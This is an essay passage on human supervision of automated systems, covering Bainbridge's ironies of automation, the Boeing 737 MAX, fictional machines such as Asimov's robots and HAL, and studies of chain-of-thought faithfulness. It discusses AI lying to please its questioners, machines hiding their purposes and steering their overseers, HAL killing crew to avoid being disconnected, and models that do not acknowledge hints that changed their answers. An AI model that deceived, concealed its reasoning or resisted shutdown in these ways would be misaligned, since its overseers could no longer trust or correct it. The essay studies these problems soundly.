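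People respond slowly in such a loop. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) puts the delays in human movement control at around 100 milliseconds, and longer when vision is involved. When a person balances a stick on their hand, slow seeing and thinking limit them more than slow muscles do. Eye muscles, for example, respond with much less delay when a balance reflex drives them than when vision does. In the steering experiments in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019), the errors caused by delay and by coarse information added together. A designer with limited resources has to accept more of one to reduce the other. Much the same trade-off applies to a written account, because a more detailed report takes longer to read.

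### Why monitoring is the weakest part

Thomas Sheridan's *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* (2021) divides a human supervisor's work into five steps: planning what the system should do, teaching it by giving instructions, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. A version from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. Planning, teaching and learning can usually take hours or weeks, but monitoring and intervening have to keep up with the machine. Monitoring comes before intervening because, as *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* points out, the operator must estimate the state of the system before deciding whether it needs her help.

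In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people do this badly. She was writing about industrial plants, where designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to an operator. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) describes the leftover work as an arbitrary collection of tasks, usually including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Automating the easy parts of the operator's job had made the difficult parts harder.

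Watching is the first part of human oversight to fail. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments, going back to Mackworth in 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep visual attention on something that hardly changes for more than about half an hour. Better automation leaves less to see. *Ironies of automation* (2020) applies the point to drivers whom a car maker expects to take over from a self-driving car in an emergency.

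Even an alert operator may not understand what she sees. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from a machine during an emergency has no time to do this, so she acts on minimal information, and she is also out of practice. The automation may also have hidden a fault by compensating for it until it no longer could. Bainbridge argued that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person and from more data, nobody can check each decision in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

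Strauch (2017), retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, concluded that these problems remained unsolved about 35 years later, despite much research and many accident investigations.

Supervisors of software agents seem to have adapted by monitoring very little. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used agents to write code (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers rarely watched an agent at work, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. Some relied on crude signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Redirecting an agent in the middle of a task was inefficient and unreliable, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. The developers put most of their effort into writing instructions beforehand and reviewing the work afterwards. Twelve of the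 17 worked at one large company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, which leave less to monitor.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Developers can review code after the agent has finished, but the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to correct a program in flight. On both aircraft, the program, called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

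MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by 2.5 degrees in a little under ten seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after he released them. To keep it from restarting, he had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor.

Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. According to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), the company asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2016 for permission to leave it out, and the agency agreed. Boeing assumed that crews would treat a failure as a runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a procedure that ended with the cutout switches. This argument is reasonable by the standard of discrete-event theory, provided that crews can tell both faults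 from those that call for a different response.

The safety assessment also assumed that pilots would respond quickly. FAA guidance allowed about one second to recognise such a problem and three more to respond. The House report describes a simulator session in 2012 in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) also found that the tests behind the assessment had simulated the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure that might cause it, so the test pilots did not get the other warnings that such a failure sets off.

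On the Lion Air flight, the control column shook to warn of a stall from the moment of take-off, and alerts showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, according to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019). While the first officer looked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, more than 20 times in all. The captain kept trimming it back up, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too small to counter MCAS.

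A different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the night before. That captain had not been told about MCAS either. He turned off the stabiliser motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off for the rest of the flight. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that this kind of adaptability is indispensable, though designers often treat it as a liability to control. But the crew's written report mentioned neither the shaking column nor the cutout switches, so the mechanics and the next crew did not learn of them. The captain did not need an explanation to make the right correction, and a plain record of what he did might have saved the next crew.

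The Ethiopian crew had more information, because after the first crash Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how to recognise the failure and to use the cutout switches. Ethiopia's preliminary report (2019) shows that the crew called for the switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim and gaining speed, and they could not turn the manual wheel that moves the stabiliser. The electric trim came back on nearly three minutes later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and they did not recover. Ethiopian investigators later attributed the crash to MCAS, but the US safety board objected that they had paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including the failure to reduce thrust. On either view, knowing which switches to use was not enough once the aircraft was too far out of trim for the remaining controls to correct.

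The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made several changes. MCAS now compares two sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time both sensors show the nose too high, and it can never move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Boeing also added MCAS to the manual, and pilots now practise handling its failure in a simulator. The software changes would protect even a crew that had never heard of MCAS, while the manual and the training help only if the pilots remember them in time.

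### What to do about slowness

Bainbridge argued that the right response depends on how quickly a process can fail. If an operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what is happening, a manual shutdown may be good enough. If it can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. She concluded that if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the process should not be built.

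Limits set in advance work without anyone having to react. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used "deny lists" of things an agent may not do, and some ran agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes cannot spread. A deny list can stop an agent from deleting a protected file even if nobody knows why it tried. A limit on speed or quantity also reduces the damage a delay can do. If a bank's software can pay out at most £1,000 an hour, a fault that the staff find a day late costs at most £24,000. Without the limit, a loss that started at £1 and doubled every hour would pass £16 million in the same time. But someone has to think of these limits, and the developers based theirs on failures they had already met or could imagine.

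An automatic stop needs only a signal that something has crossed a threshold, not an explanation of why. During the Flash Crash of 2010, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major stock index future for five seconds. According to the US regulators' joint report, prices stabilised when trading resumed. The report, which also explained what had caused the crash, came out nearly five months later.

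An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight, although a program on board can switch itself off, as the revised MCAS does. The signal that triggers an automatic response also has to be correct. The original MCAS responded automatically to a threshold, and it acted quickly and without human approval on data from one faulty sensor. A threshold that is too sensitive will also stop systems that are working properly, and operators may then be tempted to disable the automatic stop.

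The third remedy is to make actions reversible, which gives the supervisor more time. If a developer keeps every earlier version of her code, she can discard an agent's changes the next morning. She needs a record of what the agent changed, but no explanation of why. This only works while the effects can still be undone. A bank may be able to recall a payment before the recipient spends it, but nobody can make a leaked medical file private again after a stranger has read it. For irreversible actions, an operator can make the system wait for a person's approval. An explanation may well be useful then, since the person has to judge whether the action is right before it happens.

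These remedies work best in layers. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) presents a simple model of human movement in which accurate but slow vision guides planning while fast but crude reflexes handle disturbances. This combination is the best possible arrangement in the model, whose predictions matched how people behaved in a biking simulator. A designer can arrange supervision in the same way, with automatic limits and stops as the reflexes and a person as the planner. The person then needs explanations in time to set the thresholds or decide whether to restart the system after a stop, and these decisions are usually not urgent.

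## Machines that are asked to explain themselves in fiction

Fiction writers often put a person in charge of a machine she cannot understand or cannot stop. The machines in these stories can usually talk, so the supervisor can ask what has gone wrong, and much of the plot depends on what she can do with the answer. Some supervisors, like the bank clerk, get a full explanation but cannot act on it, while others can act but get no explanation.

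The best-known series of such stories is by the American writer Isaac Asimov. His *I, Robot* (1950) collects nine stories about the robots of one company, U.S. Robots, whose engineers build Three Laws into every robot's brain. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. The Daily Omnivore's *Three Laws of Robotics* (2012) relates that Asimov later argued ordinary tools follow much the same rules. A hammer has a handle to make it safe, has to do its job, and should stay in one piece while doing it.

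None of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics requires a robot to tell the truth. A robot must answer a question when ordered to, but the First Law overrides the order if the true answer would hurt a person. The plots of "Liar!" and "The Evitable Conflict" depend on this gap.

### A robot that cannot say what went wrong

In "Catch That Rabbit", two field engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, are testing a mining robot on an asteroid. The robot, DV-5 or "Dave", directs six smaller robots through a "positronic field" that nobody at the company understands. The robots work perfectly when a person is watching, but three times when nobody was watching, they brought back no ore. Powell asks Dave what happened. Dave answers that as far as it knows nothing went wrong, and that it cannot explain the missing ore and does not remember. Donovan suspects Dave is lying. Powell replies that robots cannot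 knowingly lie. A two-hour test of Dave's brain finds no fault.

Powell then puts a screen over his desk and sees the robots leave their work to march in formation. The marching stops as soon as the two men come near, so they cannot study the fault at close range. They question one of the six smaller robots. It knows only that each time Dave sent an order, a second order, to march, arrived before it could take in the first. The men watch the screen in four-hour shifts for eight days and see eight more breakdowns, but they still cannot tell what the first order was.

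The smaller robot's record is more useful than anyone's explanation. The robot can list what the team was doing on four of the occasions: working a difficult outcrop, propping up a roof, laying precise charges and dealing with a small cave-in. Donovan realises that these were all emergencies and suggests creating one. He and Powell blast the tunnel roof, accidentally trap themselves with about six hours of oxygen, and see the robots dance away. Powell shoots one of the six smaller robots. Dave recovers at once and comes to dig them out.

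Powell had guessed that Dave breaks down when it has to command all six robots simultaneously, which happens only in an emergency. It can cope with five. The correction came first and led to the explanation, much as Kalman's outsider learns about a system by experiment. The explanation also narrowed the search for a repair. Before the shot, the engineers faced some twenty thousand circuits, any of which might be bad. Afterwards they needed to check only those that work harder for six robots than for five, which Donovan thought might be just a single coordinating circuit.

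They could have kept the mine running without knowing any of this, since, as Powell points out early on, they can watch the screen and walk over whenever the marching starts. But the company sells the robots as needing no supervision, so stopping each lapse is not enough, and someone has to alter the robot. Nobody learns why the robots danced, though Powell's best guess is that Dave was twiddling its fingers.

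### A false account of good work

In "Reason", the same two engineers run a space station that beams solar energy to Earth and other planets. They assemble a robot called QT-1, or "Cutie", that is supposed to replace the station's human staff. When they tell it, truthfully, that they put it together a week ago, Cutie does not believe them. It argues that no being can create another superior to itself, and that humans are plainly inferior because they are soft and lose consciousness every night. Cutie concludes that something greater must have made it, and decides that its creator is the station's energy converter, which it calls the Master. The other robots adopt this religion and lock the two men out of the control room.

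The men try to prove their case by building a simple robot while Cutie looks on. Cutie replies that they have only assembled parts that the Master created. When they point to the books in the library, Cutie answers that the Master supplied them for minds too weak for the truth. Powell gives up, since a robot that chooses its own postulates can prove anything.

An electron storm then crosses the beam. A deviation of a hundredth of a millisecond of arc could burn hundreds of square miles of Earth, and Cutie holds the beam to within a ten-thousandth of a millisecond. It shows Powell the readings as a kindness, but it denies that Earth exists and says it merely kept the dials at equilibrium, as the Master wished.

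Although Cutie's explanation is wrong, its record is accurate, and Powell needs only the record to judge the work. He asks what difference Cutie's beliefs make if it can handle the station. Cutie is a good regulator in Conant and Ashby's limited sense. But Donovan asks how anyone can trust the station to a robot that doesn't believe in Earth, and I don't think any supervisor would be foolish to worry about that. Cutie has handled only one storm. If a town grew up around the receiving station, for example, the dials would not show it, and Cutie would ignore anyone who told it.

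According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the engineers leave Cutie as it is because its religion makes its work more reliable. Powell, however, thinks that Cutie is obeying the First Law without knowing it, because it can hold the beam steadier than the men can and so has to keep them away from the controls. The men also have little choice. Robots are guarding their door, and Powell has dismissed Donovan's plan to disable Cutie with acid because it would never let them get close enough. They later find that they can manage without correcting it. Powell suggests sending new robots to Cutie for a week to learn the religion before they take over other stations, although nobody would have tested whether it helped there.

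### Answers that suit the questioner

The next story in the collection, "Liar!", is about a robot that knowingly lies, which Powell is sure robots cannot do. RB-34, or "Herbie", comes off the assembly line able to read minds. Making a robot brain takes 75,234 operations, and the company wants to know which of them went wrong. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, stops her colleagues from blaming one another and starts to study Herbie. Herbie sees that she is in love with a younger colleague, Milton Ashe, and falsely tells her that he loves her too. It also lies to the mathematician Peter Bogert, who wants the director's job, by telling him that the director has already resigned.

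Because Herbie reads minds, it knows how each answer will make the questioner feel. Disappointment counts as harm, so the First Law forbids Herbie from telling any truth that would disappoint. Its answers therefore reveal a lot about what each person hopes for and very little about what they asked. Nobody else can read Ashe's mind, but people discover the lies by comparing Herbie's answers with what they learn elsewhere, such as when Ashe mentions that he is getting married or when they find out that the director has not resigned.

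Calvin works out why Herbie lies and then uses the cause against it. Bogert and the director want Herbie to say what went wrong in its assembly. Having a robot solve what they could not would hurt them, but so would going without the answer. Calvin repeats this dilemma until Herbie's mind breaks down. She explains the lying correctly, but her correction destroys the only source that might have explained the mind-reading. Nearly forty years later, she still knows only that there was a mistake somewhere.

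Calvin's last word to Herbie is "Liar!", which treats the robot as if it were accountable for what it did, although by her own explanation the laws had left it no honest way to reply. Googe (2017), in a thesis on Asimov's robots, finds that the robots' moral responsibility, and people's responsibility towards them, are at issue throughout the stories. In this one, the company's staff never ask who should be held accountable for using Herbie as an adviser before anyone understood it.

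### Machines that keep their purpose to themselves

"The Evitable Conflict" takes place in 2052, when four computers called the Machines manage the world's economy, one in each region. Small things have started to go wrong. LitCharts' *I, Robot* lists a Mexican canal that is two months behind schedule, a shortfall at the mercury mines of Almadén, and a hydroponics plant that is laying people off. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, cannot get an explanation from the Machines, so he interviews the regional leaders and then consults Calvin.

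According to the fan encyclopedia TV Tropes, the Machines are unable to explain the errors. Calvin thinks they could explain them but are unwilling to. The people harmed by the errors had links to the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines, and she infers that the Machines harmed them on purpose. In her account, the Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole. They judge that humanity needs them, so they remove their opponents from positions of influence as gently as possible, and they conceal this because knowing it would make people angry and unhappy.

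Byerley had blamed the Society for ignoring the Machines' instructions and wanted to suppress it, which would have corrected the wrong party. Calvin also explains that disobeying the Machines does not correct them. If a manager departs from their instructions, they treat the departure as data and allow for it in the next set, so the Machines now steer the people. Wiener thought that anyone who wants a servant to be both intelligent and obedient will meet this difficulty, and imagined how often a clever Greek slave must have directed the actions of his duller Roman master.

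Correction may not be impossible, since nobody in the story tries to switch a Machine off. The obstacle is at least partly that the world could not manage without the Machines, which have, as EBSCO puts it, made human conflicts avoidable "while making themselves indispensable". Calvin's explanation is also only an inference from a pattern of losses. The Machines never confirm it, and Byerley has no means of testing it. If she is wrong, he has talked himself out of investigating a fault.

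### Magic that nobody can stop

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener warned people about automation using much older stories, in which magic takes the place of the machine. He drew the same moral from several of them, that magic is literal-minded and, if it grants you anything, grants what you asked for and not what you should have asked for. That moral fits one of his three main tales much better than the other two.

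In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy alone in his master's house uses a half-remembered spell to make a broom fetch water. The broom does exactly what he meant, but when the tub overflows, he finds that he has forgotten the spell that stops it. He doesn't need the broom to explain itself, because he can see the water rising and knows what he wants to happen. He tries to correct the broom by splitting it with an axe, and each half gets up and fetches water. Then the sorcerer comes home and stops everything with a few words. A working stop command had existed all along, but the boy didn't know it. Wiener, who leaves out the axe, remarked in 1960 that if the boy had needed to look for the spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

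"The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, is a horror story about wishes granted literally. A couple wish on a dried paw for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that the machinery has killed him, and that the company, without admitting responsibility, will pay them £200. They wish him back, and when something knocks at the door in the night, they use their third and last wish to send it away. Unlike the sorcerer's apprentice, the parents can still intervene after each disaster. But they get no warning of how the paw will carry out a wish, and they did not specify that their son should live. Wiener saw the same danger in a computer programmed to win a war game. It would pursue victory even if that destroyed its own side, unless the definition of victory ruled that out.

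He thought that the danger was greatest when a wish takes an indirect route and nobody can tell how well it is going until the end. If the feedback runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, people lose the chance to turn back. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in a new self-steering car unless it had a handle with which he could take over when it headed for a tree. (The handle is of use to him because he can see the tree.)

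The third tale, from the *Thousand and One Nights*, contains the most honest account. A fisherman opens a sealed jar and releases a jinni, who announces that he will kill him and explains why. At first the jinni had meant to reward whoever freed him, but after centuries in the jar he swore to kill that person instead. The explanation is true but doesn't help the fisherman, so he says he can't believe such a huge being ever fitted into such a small jar and asks for a demonstration. The jinni climbs back in, and the fisherman puts the lid on. He escapes because the jinni can give the account he demands only by returning to a place where the fisherman has power over him. This is the only one of these tales in which asking for an account also achieves the correction, though few supervisors can arrange such a situation.

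### A committee that hears complaints

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground, each alone in a room, and a worldwide Machine with no single supervisor supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Vashti, one of them, hears gasping noises in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which replies that the defect will be put right shortly. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that it does not accept personal complaints and that she would have to send hers through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. When she asks whether anyone else has complained, that committee refuses to answer.

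That refusal is harmful because it hides how widespread the faults are. A gasp in one person's music is a nuisance, but when thousands of people have faults in their music, fruit and bathwater, they have evidence that the Machine is failing. The technician in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example could see such a pattern, but Vashti can see only her own room, and after a while she gets used to the noise. Her son Kuno tells her that the Machine is stopping, and she finds the idea absurd.

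Even Forster's committee could not have done much, because the people who serve the Machine each know only their own part of it and nobody alive understands the whole. When the beds stop appearing and the public grows angry, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. The admission is true, and it calms everyone. A well-known lecturer urges people to hold their complaints and wait patiently until the apparatus recovers. Soon afterwards the Machine stops altogether and its inhabitants die.

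The committee in Forster's "The Machine Stops" looks like a forum, since it receives complaints and gives answers, but it cannot repair anything and nobody can force it to. Its one honest account makes matters worse by removing the pressure to act. Forster doesn't suggest that anyone planned this. Wiener thought some people welcome such arrangements because they can avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by leaving it to superiors they may not question or to a device they cannot fully understand.

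### HAL

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which he wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, a talking computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. HAL reports that a part of the ship's antenna will fail within 72 hours. The astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole bring the part inside, test it and find nothing wrong. Controllers on Earth consult an identical computer, which concludes that HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames the disagreement on human error.

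The supervision works rather well up to this point. The crew have checked HAL's account against the part and against a second opinion, and they decide to disconnect HAL if it proves to be wrong. But HAL reads their lips through a window as they discuss the plan. It kills Poole and three hibernating crew members, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. When Bowman asks why, HAL tells him frankly that it knew they were planning to disconnect it and could not allow that, but the explanation doesn't help Bowman, who is stuck outside without a helmet.

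Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory modules by hand. As he works, HAL admits to some poor decisions and assures him that it will soon be back to normal, which Bowman rightly ignores. After he finishes, a recorded message plays, and he learns the real purpose of the mission, which only HAL and the hibernating crew had known on board. He has corrected the system without ever finding out why it failed.

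The diagnosis comes in the sequel, *2010*, a novel by Arthur Clarke (1982) and then a film (1984). HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, restarts the computer and works out what happened. HAL's basic purpose was to process information without distortion or concealment, but officials had ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and Poole, and it could not do both. This explanation moves much of the responsibility from the machine to the people who gave the order. In the film, the official who ran the mission says he knew nothing about the order, and nobody has to answer for it.

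The diagnosis comes nine years too late for the first crew, but the second crew can use it. To get home, they need HAL to fire the old ship's engines, which will probably destroy HAL. Chandra hides this at first, and HAL questions the countdown. When Chandra tells it the truth, HAL continues the countdown and thanks him. One of the crew had also secretly fitted a device to cut HAL's power, so they were not relying on candour alone. We can't determine from this one success whether the diagnosis was complete.

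### An inquiry after a crash

In Stanisław Lem's "Ananke" (1971), nobody gets to question the machine. Commander Pirx, a space pilot, is on Mars when a state-of-the-art ship, the *Ariel*, crashes while landing, and he joins the committee of inquiry. According to Culture.pl's *Tales of Pirx the Pilot*, his suspicions lead him to the people responsible for the ship's computer program, and so to Cornelius, his former commanding officer, who had tested it.

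Cornelius was a perfectionist who used to torment his crews over insignificant details, and he had lost his right to fly when doctors discovered his obsessive-compulsive personality. He trained the computer by his own standards, and at the critical moment of the landing it tried to perform many times more tasks than it could handle. Pirx sends Cornelius the message "Thou Art the Man", the title of a detective story by Edgar Allan Poe, and signs it as a member of the committee. Cornelius accepts responsibility for the deaths and kills himself.

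The investigators give this account only after the crash, but it is more useful than most of the explanations the machines give in these stories. It shows that the training has to change, since a faster computer trained the same way might take on even more checks. Any other ship whose computer Cornelius had trained could suffer the same overload, so the inquiry can protect crews who have not yet landed. The account also identifies someone who can answer for the result. But Pirx recognised the cause partly because he had once served under Cornelius, and an investigator who had never met him might have gone on examining the wreck.

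### What the critics dispute, and what a story can prove

In his essay "Robots in Science Fiction", Lem wrote that he could forgive Asimov many things but not the laws of robotics, because they give a false picture of what is possible. Old legends made the artificial man a villain, and Lem thought Asimov had simply reversed this by having engineers condemn the robot to be good. But he praised the central idea of Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" in his study *Fantastyka i futurologia*.

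The objection matters here because much of Asimov's evidence depends on the laws. Powell trusts Dave's honesty and Cutie's conduct because he is certain the laws hold. A real supervisor has no such guarantee and would have to take Donovan's suspicions more seriously. But Asimov hardly presents the laws as a solution. The critic James Gunn, quoted in The Daily Omnivore, argued in 1982 that readers should approach the robot stories as variations on the laws' ambiguity.

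Zebrowski (2021), in *Artificial Instinct*, makes a related complaint about Asimov's readers. She argues that scholars of AI ethics keep returning to the Three Laws, even if only to dismiss them, and admits to having done so herself. Some roboticists still try to program the laws into machines. Roger Clarke recounts that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager. Zebrowski thinks researchers would have learned more from Lem, whose stories focus on human and social failures. "Ananke" fits her description, although she draws mainly on his comic fables.

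In the fable "Trurl's Machine", an inventor builds a thinking machine that insists two and two make seven. When he tells it it is wrong, it tears itself from its foundations and hunts him. Zebrowski observes that people also get angry when corrected, so engineers who try to copy the human mind should expect to copy this too. That seems fair, but it applies only to machines whose makers copy the human mind, deliberately or by accident.

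These stories can disprove general claims, because one coherent counterexample is enough. The fisherman facing the jinni shows that a supervisor who receives a true account cannot always correct the machine, and Bowman shows that a supervisor can sometimes correct it without one. The cases can be invented, as long as the argument doesn't depend on anything impossible in them. The jinni's magic is impossible, but a gunman who explains his motives to an unarmed hostage would be an equally good counterexample.

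Fiction is almost worthless as evidence of how often such cases occur, because authors choose the outcomes. Powell's shot cures Dave because Asimov decided that it would, and he could as easily have made the theory wrong and left the two engineers to suffocate. Authors also choose the subjects, and a machine that gives an accurate account and then accepts a sensible repair does not make much of a plot. A reader who judged by these stories would expect almost every talking machine to be mistaken, lying or murderous. Finding out how often real systems give false accounts requires collecting a large number of accounts and comparing them with what the systems did.

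## Whether a system's account of itself is true

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. It is plausible if the reader finds it believable, whether or not it gives the reason that produced the output. If a bank's program refuses a loan and gives low income as the reason, the explanation sounds just as sensible whether the program relied on the applicant's income or her postcode. A reader can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but to judge faithfulness she has to compare it with how the program behaves.

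An unfaithful explanation may still give a good reason for the decision. A program might refuse a loan based only on the applicant's postcode, while its explanation gives low income as the reason. If the applicant could never have repaid the loan, low income justifies the refusal even though it played no part in the program's decision.

The usual test is to change an input that the explanation does not mention and see whether the output changes. If the bank's program refuses a loan and gives low income as the reason, a tester can resubmit the application with only the postcode changed. If the program then grants the loan, the postcode affected the decision and the explanation left it out. She can also test the stated reason by raising the income and keeping the original postcode. If the program still refuses, income may have played no part, or there may have been two reasons for the refusal,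 either of which was enough.

Some programs answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the tester has to repeat each version often enough to tell an effect from chance. She also can't try every input, so the test can show that an explanation is unfaithful but can't fully confirm that it is faithful. An omission is not a fault if the missing part would not have changed the supervisor's decision.

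### People explaining their own choices

People do badly on this test too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly all of them denied that it had affected their choice.

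In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then took a word association test. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when they had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pair raised the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

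Nisbett and Wilson also retell an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and the person typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. One subject, a psychology professor, said the idea came from imagining monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the subjects mentioned the hint. But Maier had first shown some people a different hint that he knew to be useless, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

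Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own responses mostly report causes they judge to be plausible, rather than looking inward. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which 152 students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected them. Yet 86% of those who had read it thought it had increased the effect, and students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same. When people's explanations of their own reactions match what others would guess, they may well be guessing too.

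Self-reports can still be true. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. They had also chosen situations in which they thought people would be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the subjects' reports. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of the 1977 article mixed because it was perhaps the most cited article in the recent study of consciousness, but nobody was running a research programme that continued it.

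People often give believable but wrong reasons for what they do, and a machine can do the same. The error is easier to catch in a machine because a researcher can put the same question to the same model thousands of times, with and without a hint, while a person who has already made a choice cannot make it again as if for the first time.

### Hints that change a model's answer

Many language models are now reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Because the chain of thought comes first, it may help produce the answer, whereas a shopper's explanation after making a choice comes too late to have affected it.

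In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without hints, then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted the hint as an influence only if the model changed its answer to the one in the hint, which happened 10,276 times with the five text hints. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the chains of thought from these cases and judged that 69.7% of them presented the answer as depending on the hint. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended little on the model's size.

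Young also classified the same cases by searching for telltale phrases and sending the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
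| The question's hidden data give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The phrase search counts any mention of that opinion as an acknowledgement, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on it. A chain of thought could include the opinion, some chemistry and a claim that the chemistry supports the same answer. A supervisor who reads this will know that there was a hint, but not that the model would have answered differently without it.

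These percentages depend on the model, the hint and the judge. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure, and suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Young also ran each question without a hint only once, so a few of the changed answers may be due to chance. A supervisor should not treat a rate of 70% as the probability that a particular account is true.

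It also matters which text the supervisor sees, because someone who receives only the final answer will usually not learn of the hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, but it may arise because the instructions asked for exactly one answer, and a short answer has little room for reasons.

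The kind of influence also seems to matter. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A bank that tested a program only with bad advice might conclude that the program reports all the advice it uses.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion makes a model consider option B first, and the model then makes a mistake in the chemistry and settles on B. A chain of thought that sets out only the chemistry is incomplete, but its steps may still have led to the answer. This is a good objection if a supervisor wants to find the mistake in the chemistry, but it is less helpful if they need to know whether the opinions of important people sway the model.

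Changing the chain of thought instead of the question can help show whether the steps matter. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, reworded them and inserted mistakes into them. If the answer stays the same after researchers corrupt the reasoning, the model probably did not need that reasoning. They found that the influence of the chain of thought varied a lot between tasks, so a model whose written reasoning is informative in arithmetic may still write reasoning that has little effect on its answers in other tasks.

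### Reports about internal states

A supervisor might also ask a model what is going on inside it. But language models have learned from a great deal of text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce convincing descriptions without examining anything. Even a model that correctly calls itself a neural network may only be repeating what it learned in training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore requires a report to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. The model must also not have inferred the state by reading its own earlier output.

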